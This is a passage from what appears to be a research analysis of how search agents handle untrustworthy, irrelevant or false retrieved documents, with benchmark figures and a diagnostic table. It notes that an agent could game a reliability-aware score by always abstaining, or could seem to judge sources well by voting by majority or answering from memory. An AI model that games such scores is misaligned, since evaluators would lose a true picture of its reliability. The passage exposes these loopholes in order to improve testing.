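| DR-Tulu, no reasoning | 55.1 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 21.6 | 11.8 / 73.9 | 7.3 / 66.9 |

Search-R1, trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and format, hardly reacted to untrustworthy sources. This did not hurt its accuracy here, because those documents still had the right facts. The scenario therefore tests whether an agent detects warning signs, but not whether caution would improve its answers. With irrelevant documents, Search-R1 almost never abstained, and its wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.

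Identifying a problem with the documents didn't guarantee a sensible response. When every document was irrelevant, nearly 80% of SpiqaDR's sampled reasoning steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly 100% on HotpotQA mentioned this, but SpiqaDR still gave a wrong answer in 52.2% of runs.

When DR-Tulu was given irrelevant documents, turning off its reasoning hardly changed the share of correct answers, but wrong answers more than doubled. With reasoning on, 36.1% of runs ended without a properly marked answer, so the reasoning seems to have prevented wrong answers mainly by keeping the model from answering. Measuring only accuracy would have missed both the increase in wrong answers and the runs without a marked answer.

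Rousseau and colleagues also propose a reliability-aware score. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong or missing one scores 0. Abstaining or running out of searches scores 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of documents that look trustworthy multiplied by the share that are relevant and the share that are factual. When one of these shares was 0%, high-effort GPT-5-mini averaged 0.96, although only 27% of its answers were correct. An agent that always abstained would score 1 in that setting, so a test should report the full list of outcomes alongside the score.

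Without search, the systems answered between 19% and 69% of the HotpotQA questions from memory, but at most 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. A test of trace training needs the same no-search baseline, because a model that ignores false snippets and answers from memory could otherwise appear to judge sources well.

The scenario in which half the documents are false comes closest to a conflict between sources, but it favours agents that pick the most frequent answer, because the true documents draw on the same evidence while the false ones don't share an account. Such an agent could do well here and still answer 274 to the Saturn question. Adding several copies of one false document would help reveal whether an agent is doing this. DeepStress also returns only one document per search, so it doesn't test how an agent handles conflicting results from a single search.

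### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More refusals, but no more correct answers | The model has learned when to refuse, but not how to choose between sources | Mistaken refusals, and refusal questions from a new source |
| Correct verdicts, then a wrong answer | The model fails to compare the snippets, or the answer doesn't depend on the trace | Whether the answer changes when the verdicts do |
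| Wrong verdicts, then a correct answer | The model answers from memory or directly from the text | The same question without snippets, then without a trace |
| Better grounding, but the same accuracy | The model cites more often | Grounding among responses that cite something |
| Separate labels work as well as full traces | The labels help, but writing them before the answer doesn't | Whether shorter outputs keep the gain |
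| Shuffled verdicts work as well as correct ones | The model has learned the format | How many verdicts the shuffle changed |
| Filler works as well as a trace | Extra computation, or a test that is too small | The confidence interval for the difference |
| The gain disappears with the trace turned off | The trace helps as computation, or the model never practised answering directly | A version that also trains on direct answers |
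| Gains on constructed conflicts, but not on web pages | The model detects signs of editing | Unedited pages that are out of date |
| Lower scores when the sources agree | The model invents disagreements | Conflict labels on questions without conflict |
| Many missing answers | Traces repeat themselves or reach the length limit | The share of unfinished traces |
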